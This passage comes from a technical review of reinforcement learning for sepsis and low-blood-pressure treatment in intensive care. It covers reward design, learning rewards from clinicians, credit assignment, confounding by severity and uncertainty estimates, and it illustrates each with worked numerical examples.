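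Some of the decisions counted as unsafe were probably appropriate. After a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), the brain's arteries can go into spasm, and clinicians may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure deliberately high. A penalty on high doses at high pressure trains the policy to avoid this, unless the state records the diagnosis. The data probably also included some dying patients whose low blood pressure clinicians had chosen not to treat, although the team had tried to exclude such patients.

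### Splitting the value by type of reward

Once a reward has several parts, a screen can show how much each part contributes to a recommendation. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, kept a separate Q-value for each type of reward, c, and added them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Subtracting two actions' values for each type of reward shows why the policy prefers one action to the other. In the worked example with w = 50, the vasopressor has a total value of 57 and fluid has 54. The vasopressor is 6 points ahead on survival and 3 points behind on lasting harm. A clinician who cares more about lasting harm than the designer did can see at once where to object.

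A reward with ten types would produce ten such differences, which is a lot to take in at the bedside. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. If the vasopressor were also 1 point ahead on ventilator time, the screen could leave that out, because 6 points for survival already outweigh 3 points for harm.

Splitting the expected reward by type is misleading unless every part is calculated for the same later treatment. An earlier algorithm learned each part as if the program would afterwards pursue only that type of reward. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid game, the program stopped next to a treasure chest and walked into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the part for gold was calculated as if there was still time to collect gold first,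 so waiting always seemed worth more than taking the treasure.

The same mistake in medicine would combine the survival expected after aggressive treatment with the harm expected after gentle treatment, though no patient can have both. The team's algorithm avoids this mistake by choosing the next action by its total value and then updating every part of the value for that action. The team proved that the algorithm converges to the correct parts when the policy is stored as a table, as the AI Clinician's is.

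They designed the method for experts in reinforcement learning and tested it on the grid game and a simulated moon landing. Saulières lists several later systems that combine it with other kinds of explanation. But the method can only split the reward into parts that the designer put there. The AI Clinician's reward covers only survival, so the method would produce a single bar labelled "survival".

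### Recovering goals from clinicians' decisions

Instead of asking a designer to write down the goals, researchers can try to work them out from what clinicians did. This is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues applied it to the treatment of low blood pressure, on the assumption that clinicians choose a treatment for the results they expect from it:

1. A model predicts the patient's readings two hours later under each possible treatment. Sicker patients receive more treatment, so the team weighted the records to correct for this.
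2. One program proposes treatments, while a second tries to tell the proposals and their predicted results from the clinicians' own. Each improves by competing with the other.
3. The second program gradually learns which results clinicians seem to aim for, and this becomes the recovered reward.

The team required the reward to be a sum of separate curves, one for each reading:

reward = f₁(blood pressure) + f₂(lactate) + f₃(heart rate) + …

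Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. It lets a clinician look at the curve for blood pressure and see which pressures get the most points.

Chang and colleagues first tried the method in a sepsis simulator, where they knew the true reward because they had written it. When the true reward was made of curves, their method came closer to it than the versions that used straight lines or ignored future results. They then applied it to 9,404 intensive care stays. The recovered reward rose once mean blood pressure passed 65, fell again above 100, and dropped when lactate went above 2. It was close to a reward clinicians had designed by hand. But it was also high at a systolic pressure of around 200 and a heart rate of 20, which no clinician would aim for, though readable curves make such errors easy to find.

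The main objection to learning a reward from behaviour is that the learned reward copies clinicians' errors. Suppose the clinician in the worked example gives fluid. A program that takes the model's probabilities as given will infer that w is above 100, meaning that the clinician thinks lasting harm is more than half as bad as death. But the clinician may not have known that the vasopressor saves more lives, or may have followed the habit of the unit, in which case the inferred w would not reflect the clinician's values.

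Even a perfect clinician's decisions would not be enough to identify the reward, because many rewards fit the same decisions. For example, giving fluid is equally consistent with w = 101 and w = 1,000. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which treatment is best. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every treatment equally good.

Chang and colleagues' results show that this problem arises in practice. A policy based on the reward made of curves matched 74.7% of clinicians' decisions, and one based on the reward made of straight lines matched 74.8%. Yet the straight-line reward was higher for lower systolic pressure, higher lactate and deeper coma, even though clinicians were treating these patients for low blood pressure. Agreement with clinicians' decisions is therefore very weak evidence that a recovered reward is right.

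Much of the program's agreement with clinicians came from a training step that pushes it to copy them directly. Without this step, agreement under the curve-based reward fell from 74.7% to 12.9%.

In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid copying clinicians' errors by ranking decisions before learning from them. They use a rule, written with clinical guidance, to identify decisions that did immediate harm when a better option was evident. They train a bad policy on those decisions and a good policy on the rest, then mix the two equally to get a middling one. Finally, they fit a reward that reflects this ranking, so the final policy can in principle do better than the clinicians it learned from.

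The method was tested on past records of 19,711 courses of sepsis treatment and 7,234 of diabetes treatment. Estimated mortality in sepsis was 19.6% lower than with the best competing method, and the estimated rate of high long-term blood sugar in diabetes was 12.2% lower.

This answers part of the objection, but it moves the judgement from the reward to the rule, so clinicians would need to inspect the rule as carefully as they would a reward. The rule assesses only one step ahead, so it will count a treatment as bad if it hurts at first and helps later. The paper also acknowledges that several rewards could explain the same behaviour, and its method finds only one of them.

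Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, look for a set of acceptable rewards instead. A reward is acceptable if the policies it leads to don't perform too differently from past practice, and if the records are good enough to evaluate those policies with high confidence. They demonstrate the idea on artificial problems and in critical care.

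A set of rewards could be more useful to a clinician than a single one. If the acceptable values of w ran from 20 to 80, the vasopressor would be the better choice at every value, so clinicians wouldn't need to agree on an exact one. If they ran from 50 to 150, the choice would depend on a value judgement that can't be made from the records. But requiring policies to perform similarly to past practice may also exclude a reward that would lead to much better care.

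### Checking a reward against experts' rankings

Many clinicians would find it easier to say which of two patients did better than to assign a number to the loss of a kidney. This suggests checking a reward by seeing whether the patient courses it scores highly are the ones experts consider good.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used a large language model to score the patient's course in 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis, based on the discharge summaries. A score of 1 meant death after a rapid and possibly preventable decline, 3 meant survival with severe unresolved complications, and 5 meant survival with a good recovery. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. Their scores agreed with the model's about as well as with one another's (0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect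 agreement).

The team then trained a reward so that better courses would earn higher totals. If R is the total reward of a course, the chance that course i is better than course j is:

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

For example, if course i scores two points higher than the other course, it has an 88% chance of being better. Training gave more weight to pairs of courses whose scores were far apart and whose summaries both contained a lot of information about sepsis treatment.

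On patients held back from training, the learned reward correlated only moderately (0.63) with the scores the clinicians had confirmed. Tan and colleagues also compared it with three standard rewards. One used death alone, another added intermediate rewards based on SOFA and lactate, and the third added intermediate rewards based on NEWS2, a warning score calculated from vital signs. The table shows how closely each reward tracked patients' outcomes, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect match.

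| Reward | Days free of organ support | Death in hospital | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Death only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| Death, SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| Death and NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 | 0.41 |

A reward that included a severity score tracked days free of organ support less well than one based on death alone. Designers add such scores to capture more of the patient's recovery, so this result counts against using them. The learned reward did better, but its 0.59 for condition at discharge overstates its performance, because the team measured condition by where patients went on leaving hospital, and the summary given to the language model included that destination.

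Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm. The further clinicians' doses were from a policy's recommendations, the fewer days patients spent free of organ support, and this link was strongest for the policy trained on the learned reward. The link was weaker, but still present, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

An association between following the policy's recommendations and better outcomes is poor evidence that following them would help. The policy tends to recommend small doses, so its recommendations will differ most from what clinicians did when they gave large doses, often to patients who were getting worse. The team adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how they deteriorated afterwards. They describe the results as associations and make no claim about cause.

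Xu and colleagues used a related check to choose among rewards that a language model had written as computer code. One criterion was how well the total reward correlated with a score for survival and organ function. In the published formula, the organ part is the share of time a patient's SOFA score stays close to its admission value. A patient whose organs recover quickly would therefore score lower on this part than one who stays as ill as on admission. They describe this part as a measure of rising SOFA scores, so the formula may not be what they intended. A clinician would probably notice the problem, but only if someone explained the formula in words.

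### Whether reward design is the bottleneck

In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) argue that reward design is the main obstacle to reinforcement learning in clinical care. They point out that health care, unlike games, has no built-in score, so someone has to craft, validate and interpret one. They want researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs, and the field to credit this work as research in its own right. In *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) takes a step toward such benchmarking by comparing sepsis policies under standardized versions of three rewards, one each based on outcome, SOFA and NEWS2.

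Tan and colleagues' experiment supports the argument, because the policies differed even though the algorithm stayed the same. Publishing the reward would also give clinicians the number they need to dispute a recommendation. But calling the reward the bottleneck is an overstatement. Ji and colleagues found that their sepsis model favoured high vasopressor doses, and they suspected this was because some of its estimates were based on too few patients, a problem that a better reward would not have fixed.

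## Which decisions led to the outcome

The AI Clinician receives a single reward of +100 or −100 for about 14 successive choices of fluid and vasopressor. Working out how much each choice contributed to the outcome is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961.

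A doctor who takes over a patient on the third day may ask which earlier treatment led to the patient's current condition. The doctor may also ask which coming decision matters most, because that is the one to discuss with a senior colleague.

The algorithm, by contrast, has to find a good policy from a late reward, and it can succeed without showing anyone which decisions mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a simple game in which the first move alone determines the result. Every later move is optimal, because no alternative would do better, but none affects the outcome. A screen that labelled every move "optimal" would be correct, but it wouldn't show that only the first move mattered.

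In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) name credit assignment and delayed rewards among the reasons few explanation methods exist for reinforcement learning.

### How the value changes during one patient's course

Many algorithms learn from the temporal-difference error, which compares the value of the patient's state before and after a step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

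Here r is the reward at that step, and V(s) is the value of state s, the expected return if the policy makes every decision from there on. In the fictitious example, which has no discounting, the policy gives the vasopressor, so the starting state is worth 62. The stable state is worth 80 and the worse state 20.

Suppose one patient receives the vasopressor, stabilizes and survives. The value rises from 62 to 80, a change of +18. The reward is then 100 where the model predicted 80, a change of +20. A second patient receives the vasopressor, gets worse and dies. The value falls from 62 to 20, a change of −42. The reward is then −100 where the model predicted 20, a change of −120.

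Both patients received the vasopressor in the same state, so the 60-point difference between +18 and −42 is due to chance. The choice between the two drugs makes a difference of only 6 points. If a developer plotted these changes and marked the steepest drops, a clinician would probably conclude that the vasopressor harmed the second patient, whose first drop comes just after it.

### Separating the choice from chance

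Averaging over many patients removes the chance. Among patients given the vasopressor, the average change over the first four hours is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × (−42) = 0. Among patients given fluid, it is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × (−42) = −6. This average is the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An algorithm can learn from individual changes because the effects of chance cancel out across thousands of them. A clinician looking at one patient's record can't rely on this averaging.

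Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show that a patient's return splits exactly into three parts. They compare it to two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Both made equally good choices, so the difference between them is luck. Without discounting, the formula is:

return = V(start) + sum of advantages + sum of chance effects

The chance effect at each step is the value of the state the patient reached minus the average value of the states the same action could have led to. For fluid, that average is 56, so a patient who stabilized on fluid gained 24 points from chance.

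| Course | Starting value | Choice of drug | Chance, first four hours | Chance, afterwards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor, stable, survival | 62 | 0 | +18 | +20 | 100 |
| Vasopressor, worse, death | 62 | 0 | −42 | −120 | −100 |
| Fluid, stable, survival | 62 | −6 | +24 | +20 | 100 |
| Fluid, worse, death | 62 | −6 | −36 | −120 | −100 |

The vasopressor scores 0 only because it is compared with a policy that always gives it. If the baseline is instead clinicians who give each drug half the time, the starting value is 59 and the two drugs score +3 and −3. The scores still differ by 6 points, but a display of advantages has to show whose practice is the baseline.

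"Chance" also needs explaining, because it covers everything the model doesn't attribute to a recorded action. The AI Clinician's actions don't include antibiotics, so if a patient deteriorates because an antibiotic came six hours late, this calculation counts that as bad luck, although a case review should find the delay.

### When a later decision matters more

The doctor also asked about decisions still to come. One measure of how much a decision matters is the difference in value between the best action and another, usually the second best. Pignatelli and colleagues call this the action gap. For the choice between vasopressor and fluid, the gap is 6 points.

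Now suppose the policy's treatment in the worse state gives a 60% chance of survival, but the unit's usual follow-up gives 50%. Under usual follow-up, the worse state is worth 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × (−100) = 0 instead of 20. For a patient who reaches that state, the later decision is worth 20 points, over three times as much as the first one.

It also changes the value of the vasopressor now:

- with the policy's follow-up: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62
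- with usual follow-up: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56

Giving fluid and then following the policy's later advice also has a value of 56. A unit that follows only the first recommendation therefore has the same predicted survival as a unit that follows only the later one, 78%. Predicted survival is 81% for a unit that follows both.

The "62" on the screen is therefore correct only if clinicians also follow the later advice, and those who negotiate over each recommendation often will not. A display could show both values, 62 and 56, and identify the situation in which following the later advice makes the difference. The doctor would then know to plan for deterioration, which matters more here than the choice of drug.

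### Moving a late reward to earlier steps

Some algorithms deal with a late reward by paying it out earlier. The early sepsis work in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) gave rewards only at the end, and its conclusion calls the resulting credit assignment "quite sparse". Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed a general way to fill the gap:

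1. Train a model on completed sequences to predict the final return at every step, from everything that has happened so far.
2. Subtract each prediction from the next one.
3. Pay out the difference as the reward for that step.

*Align-RUDDER* (2020) gives the rule as a formula, where g is the prediction:

reward at step t = g(course up to t) − g(course up to t − 1)

The differences add up to the final prediction, so the total reward stays about the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that moving the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their program learned exponentially faster than standard temporal-difference methods. It also improved scores on Atari games, mostly those with long delays.

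This helps the algorithm much more than the reader. In the worked example, an ideal predictor would assign the first patient 62 points at the start, then +18 and +20. The last two are the same as the temporal-difference errors, so they still include all the effects of chance. They show when the patient's prospects changed, but the change may have nothing to do with the treatment given at that step.

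The predictor may also credit the wrong step. If a late state contains everything relevant, the predictor can predict the outcome from that state and ignore the treatment that produced it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". In sepsis, a predictor might credit a normal lactate reading on day three instead of the treatment that lowered lactate on day one. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), an implementation of RUDDER, gives the predictor the changes between states instead of the states themselves, which should make this shortcut harder.

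Sepsis researchers have used a simpler relative of the same idea. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from the difficulty of telling which action was responsible for a death. A neural network predicts the probability of death, f, from the patient's current observations, and each step earns a reward for lowering it:

reward = log[f(now) / (1 − f(now))] − log[f(next) / (1 − f(next))]

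In the worked example, the risk of death is 19% at the start, 10% in the stable state and 40% in the worse state. The reward is therefore +0.75 for becoming stable and −1.04 for getting worse. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that such a network learns the risk under clinicians' past treatment, and that the same readings may carry a different risk under a new policy. If 50% of patients in the worse state survived with past follow-up, the network would predict a 50% risk of death there, even for a policy that could reduce it to 40%.

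Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the question, which brings it closer to the one the doctor asks on day three. Given the known outcome, they ask how relevant a past action was, and they measure this with a ratio:

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

The top of the ratio is how often the policy chose action a in state s in the cases that ended with this outcome. The bottom is how often it chooses a in state s overall. A ratio of 1 means the action had no bearing on the outcome.

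Suppose clinicians give each drug to half of the patients in the example. Of those who survive, 50.9% had the vasopressor, a ratio of 1.02 to the overall share. Of those who die, 46.3% had it, a ratio of 0.93. Both ratios are close to 1, so the doctor would learn that the choice of drug probably had little to do with how this patient fared, which is more useful than seeing a marked drop of 42 points. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on small illustrative tasks, where the program generates its own experience. The method is harder to apply to hospital records, for reasons given below.

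### Credit for questions that reduce uncertainty

An outcome can depend on the questions asked before treatment as well as on the treatment itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* examines these questions. A language model with 4 billion parameters is given a simulated patient whose severity is hidden. It can ask about one finding at a time, losing 0.03 points per question, before it commits to an action. The final score depends on how well the action suits the true severity.

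If the program receives only the final score, it can't tell which question helped. The researchers therefore added a credit for each question, equal to the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the hidden severity:

credit = H(before the answer) − H(after the answer), where H = −Σ p log p

For instance, if two severities are equally likely, H is 0.69. If the answer makes one of them 90% likely, H falls to 0.33 and the question gets a credit of 0.37. A repeated question gets no credit. Training multiplies this credit by a weight, λ, and adds the result to the final score. The tests use only the final score, so a program can't do well in them just by collecting credit.

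The main experiment was a diagnostic task with 60 test cases, and the researchers trained each version three times. Information credit raised the average score from 0.285 to 0.313, although the two versions' ranges overlapped. The gain was clearer in the 35 moderately severe cases. When the program tried each case 12 times, the share of cases with at least one attempt close to the best possible score rose from 38% to 67%.

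The program still asked too few questions. The best possible procedure asks about 3.9 per case. The untrained model asked 2.5, training on the final score alone cut this to 1.8, and information credit raised it only to 2.1. There were only two high-risk cases, too few to show whether the credit makes the program safer in emergencies.

The right weight on the information credit, λ, also depends on the task. In a dosing task, the best procedure needs about 2.8 questions, but the program asked 1.2 at λ = 0.03 and 4.1 at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.1 it asked 2.7, but its average score was slightly lower than with no information credit. In a third task, reviewing medication refills, the program first learned from good examples, and further training then worsened its results on high-risk cases, with or without the credit.

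This kind of credit is easy for a clinician to read, since it shows which answer narrowed down the diagnosis. But a question can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing the treatment, and the paper itself suggests rewarding questions for their effect on the decision instead. The credit also depends on the order of the questions. When two findings carry the same information, the program gives all the credit to whichever it asked about first.

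The simulated patients always answer correctly, and the researchers set the scores by hand, so the results are about training methods and provide no evidence about patient care.

### Looking for points where clinicians choose differently

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead identified the decisions that matter by looking for situations in which clinicians had treated similar patients differently. They limited the policy's advice to those situations.

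They used 15,653 intensive care stays with low blood pressure, divided into 1-hour steps and described by 123 variables. There were four possible actions: no treatment, fluid only, vasopressor only, or both. The method has four stages:

1. Learn which variables best predict the clinicians' choice of treatment, and use them to measure how similar two patients are.
2. Find the moments at which clinicians had given at least two of the treatments to 20 or more similar patients each.
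3. Group these moments into clusters, which the team calls decision regions. Split any cluster in which patients on different treatments differ too much on average.
4. Shorten each patient's record to the regions that the patient passed through, and solve for the best action in each one.

This reduced 102,844 hourly steps to 19 decision regions. Outside those regions, the model assumes that clinicians carry on as usual. A clinician can read a 19-row policy in a few minutes, but nobody could read the AI Clinician's 750 rows that quickly.

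For every region, Zhang and colleagues also charted how patients' readings changed after each treatment and which region patients tended to enter next. They solved the problem with three different rewards and got largely similar policies. All three policies had a higher estimated value than current practice, though the team warns that such estimates can't establish that a policy is effective or even safe.

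Only some of the policies' advice in the 19 regions made clinical sense. In one region, blood pressure was only slightly low, and lactate and urine output were unremarkable. Clinicians tended to give vasopressors there, but two of the three policies recommended no treatment, which the team found reasonable. In two other regions, the policies recommended fluid and vasopressor together for patients who had already received high doses, a treatment clinicians had been more hesitant to give.

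The most worrying advice was for the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, where two of the policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to do badly whatever anyone did, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating them. Alternatively, clinicians may have left patients untreated when they looked likely to recover, which would make "no treatment" look better than it was. The records don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

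The method finds decisions on which clinicians disagree, whether or not those decisions are important. If every clinician gives the same treatment in a certain state, that decision will never appear among the regions, even if every patient's life depends on it. The method also loses the order of treatments, because it counts a patient who receives fluid and then a vasopressor within one region as having had both. Several clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study cared about that order.

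### When sicker patients get stronger treatment

Xu and colleagues warn of "superstitious learning" in intensive care data, where a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best treatment. Data from enough patients will average out chance, but not differences in severity that also influenced the treatment. This problem, which statisticians call confounding, arises when clinicians give the stronger treatment to patients who look worse. The records will then show more deaths after that treatment, and a program may attribute them to the treatment rather than the illness.

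Another fictitious example shows how large the error can be. It has 1,000 patients in the same recorded state, half of whom are sicker in a way that the variables don't record, such as mottled skin. In both halves, the vasopressor raises survival by 3 percentage points, as in the original example. Clinicians give it to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others.

| Patients | Given vasopressor | Survival | Given fluid | Survival |
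|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sicker | 400 | 66% | 100 | 63% |
| 500 less sick | 100 | 96% | 400 | 93% |
| All 1,000, as recorded | 500 | 72% | 500 | 87% |

A program given only the bottom row will assign a Q-value of 44 to the vasopressor and 74 to fluid. It will recommend fluid by 30 points, although the vasopressor is better by 6 points for every kind of patient. Looking backwards from the deaths gives the same wrong answer, because 140 of the 205 patients who died had the vasopressor. The hindsight ratio is therefore 1.37, and the drug appears to have contributed to the deaths.

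Even a much weaker habit would hide the benefit. If clinicians gave the vasopressor to 55% of the sicker patients and 45% of the others, patients on the two drugs would survive at the same rate. The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is, when clinicians withhold it from patients they don't expect to save.

Researchers can try to reduce confounding by measuring severity and including it in the state. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes how researchers usually reduce a patient's history to a simpler set of variables, and each variable they drop is a possible confounder. Zhang and colleagues added variables that clinicians asked for and split clusters in which the treated and untreated patients differed. These adjustments work if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. That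 is doubtful in intensive care, where clinicians also rely on bedside findings that the records lack.

Restricting the advice to situations where clinicians disagree avoids comparisons with treatments that hardly anyone gave. But it assumes that the disagreement came from differences between clinicians, such as training or habit, and not from differences between patients that were visible only at the bedside. To check the reasons, Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients whose clinicians had departed from the policy's choice. The notes contained general plans such as "trend serum lactate" but no rationale for specific actions. Zhang and colleagues accept that some of the situations where clinicians disagree may well involve unmeasured confounders.

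A third reply is to write down a causal model, a diagram of what influences what, and calculate from it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the survival of patients who happened to receive a treatment from the survival to expect if everyone received it:

- P(survival | vasopressor) = 72%
- P(survival | do(vasopressor)) = 81%

The first figure can be calculated directly from the records. The second requires knowing how severity affects both treatment and survival, and according to the survey, the result is only as good as the assumptions and expertise behind the model. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for algorithms, in which Q-values are easier to learn because they measure statistical association, while causal influence is more reliable but very hard to infer from associations alone.

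Pan and Schölkopf describe the advantage as the causal effect of an action, which is correct in their setting because the state contains everything that matters. In a hospital, the −6 for fluid would be a causal effect only if the patient's recorded state also contained everything that matters.

Random assignment removes confounding by severity without a causal model, because severity can no longer influence which treatment a patient gets. But trials such as those on early vasopressors test one decision or one fixed strategy, whereas a learned policy makes a new decision every four hours.

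## How likely each outcome is and how much data supports the estimate

In the worked example, 81% of patients who get the vasopressor survive and score +100, and 19% die and score −100. The Q-value of 62 is the average of these scores, so even without confounding, no actual patient would score 62. The average is enough for an algorithm to rank two treatments, but a clinician also has to know how likely death is and whether that estimate comes from thousands of patients or a handful.

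### Turning a Q-value back into a chance of survival

Each Q-value in the worked example can be converted to a chance of survival with the formula (Q + 100) / 200, so a screen could show 81% and 78% instead of 62 and 56. The formula doesn't work if the designer adds discounting or intermediate rewards.

With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the AI Clinician, an 81% chance of survival gives a Q-value of 54 if the final reward always arrives after 14 steps. The formula converts that to 77%. If patients die after 3 steps or leave alive after 20, the same 81% chance gives a Q-value of 48, which converts to 74%. To undo the discount, a developer would need to know when patients die or recover, which the Q-value doesn't show.

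Intermediate rewards cause a bigger problem, because the same value can then correspond to different chances of survival. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), for example, describes policies trained with "shaped" rewards, which add points during the patient's stay. With such rewards, 62 could mean an 81% chance of survival and no other points, or a 71% chance of survival, worth 42 points, plus 20 points for good readings.

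A developer can avoid both problems by calculating a second value for the same policy, with a reward of 1 for survival, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. The result is the predicted chance of survival if clinicians follow the policy. The policy can still choose treatments by its original reward.

### Chance variation and lack of data

A predicted survival of 81% is uncertain in two ways. Outcome uncertainty, which technical papers call "aleatoric", is the chance variation in what happens to patients, and it remains however many records there are. Knowledge uncertainty, which they call "epistemic", comes from having too few relevant records, and more of them would reduce it.

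Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) argue in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* that clinicians should respond differently to outcome uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. If only outcome uncertainty is high, there is enough data to show that similar patients fare very differently from one another, so clinicians should watch the patient closely. If knowledge uncertainty is high, they should give the model's recommendation little weight.

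Suppose the figures in the worked example come from 20 past patients given the vasopressor and 400 given fluid.

| | Vasopressor | Fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients | 20 | 400 |
| Survival | 81% | 78% |
| Q-value | 62 | 56 |
| Spread of individual patients' scores (standard deviation) | 78 | 83 |
| Uncertainty in the Q-value itself (standard error) | 18 | 4 |

With 4,000 vasopressor patients instead of 20, the standard error would fall from 18 to about 1. The spread of individual scores would stay at 78, because each patient's survival would still depend on chance.

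The same numbers give a 95% interval for the difference in survival, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data:

standard error = √(0.81 × 0.19 / 20 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 400) = 0.09

difference = 3 ± 1.96 × 9 = about −15 to +21 percentage points

The vasopressor might save 21 more patients in every hundred, or lose 15 more. Almost all of this doubt comes from the 20 patients. With unlimited records of patients given fluid, the interval would still run from about −14 to +20. It would take roughly 1,400 patients on each treatment for a 3-point advantage to stand clear of zero. (The formula is only approximate for a group as small as 20.)

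Policies tend to choose treatments with little data, because they pick the highest of many estimates and small samples are more likely to produce very high estimates by chance. If a state has 25 possible treatments, each with a true survival rate of 80% and 20 past patients, there is an 83% chance that at least one will show a survival rate of 95% or more by luck, and the policy will recommend it.

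A reinforcement learning policy can recommend treatments that are rare in the data. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), the treatments that a standard policy recommended had an average of 5.3 observations per state, compared with 138.2 for the treatments clinicians chose most often. A survival estimate from five patients has a margin of error of more than 30 percentage points, compared with about 7 for an estimate from 138 patients. Two policies trained with the paper's method, which limits departures from past practice, recommended treatments with averages of 61 and 56 observations.

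These intervals account only for the uncertainty that comes from small samples. In the earlier example of confounding, 500 patients received each drug, and recorded survival was 15 percentage points lower with the vasopressor. The 95% interval runs from −20 to −10, although the vasopressor raises survival by 3 points. More records would narrow the interval but would not correct the error from confounding.

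The same problem appeared in a system built to report its confidence. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues estimated the confidence in each recommendation and identified treatments that were rare in the records. They found that reinforcement learning was biased against aggressive treatment, and they had to correct for this separately because the bias can't be detected from a confidence level.

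### Learning the whole range of outcomes

When a reward can take more than two values, treatments with the same average reward can carry very different risks. Suppose a full recovery scores +100, survival with lasting harm scores 0, and death scores −100.

| Treatment | Full recovery | Lasting harm | Death | Average score | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 0% | 19% | 62 | −100 |
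| B | 66% | 30% | 4% | 62 | −40 |

A patient who most wants to stay alive would choose B, and one who dreads dependence might choose A. Krajna and colleagues argue that explanations of reinforcement learning must account for such attitudes to risk. A patient who is told only that A and B both have a Q-value of 62 can't use their attitude to risk to choose between them.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of returns. It works backwards from the outcomes as before, but carries the full spread from each step to the one before it:

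Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

Z is a single patient's return, which varies by chance, and its average is the Q-value. Programs often store the distribution of Z as quantiles. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the return that the worst-off tenth of patients fall below. The average return within that tenth is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), shown in the last column of the table.

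The method adds very little when the reward counts only survival, as in the AI Clinician. Without discounting, every return is +100 or −100, so the chance of survival determines the whole distribution. The distribution also doesn't show how many patients it is based on, since a program can learn a precise-looking distribution from 20 records.

### Estimating both kinds of uncertainty

A table of counts shows how many patients each estimate is based on. A neural network doesn't provide these counts, so researchers have to estimate how much its answer could change with different data. They can do this by bootstrapping, which means retraining the model many times on random resamples of the records. If resamples of 20 patients give survival rates from 65% to 95%, the data only weakly support the estimate. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware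 Control* (2021) uses bootstrapping to measure knowledge uncertainty in sepsis treatment and a distributional method to measure outcome uncertainty.

Festor and colleagues start from a range of plausible networks, each of which predicts the quantiles of the return, and calculate:

- outcome uncertainty: average each quantile over the networks, then measure how far apart the quantiles are
- knowledge uncertainty: measure how far the networks disagree about each quantile, then average over the quantiles

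For example, suppose two networks each predict two quantiles of the return, one for a bad course of illness and one for a good course. The first network predicts 20 and 100, and the second predicts −20 and 60. The average prediction is 0 for the bad course and 80 for the good one. Outcome uncertainty is the standard deviation of these two averages, which is 40. Knowledge uncertainty is 20, because each network's prediction is 20 points from the average for either course.

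The team first checked the method in small grid games. When they removed most of the data about one square, knowledge uncertainty rose at that square. When a random wind sometimes blew the program off a cliff, outcome uncertainty was highest where the wind most affected the result.

They then applied it to an intensive care model adapted from the AI Clinician. Knowledge uncertainty was high only in states with few visits, as it should be. According to the text, these were visits in the hospital records, but according to the chart's caption, they came from sampling courses under the learned policy. If the caption is right, low uncertainty would show only that the program had learned the simulator well, because a program can visit a simulated state ten thousand times even if the simulator's probabilities for that state come from eleven patients.

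### Medical dead-ends

A value function can also be built to give a probability of death directly. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, used one to find treatments to avoid. They argue that researchers can't identify the best treatment from hospital records, because that would require trying alternatives, but that the records may contain enough bad outcomes to identify dangerous treatments. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

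They trained one network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. A second network received +1 for recovery and served as a check. The team proved that the first network's ideal value, Q_D, has a direct meaning:

−Q_D(s, a) = chance of entering a dead-end next + chance of dying next + chance of dying later despite the best treatment

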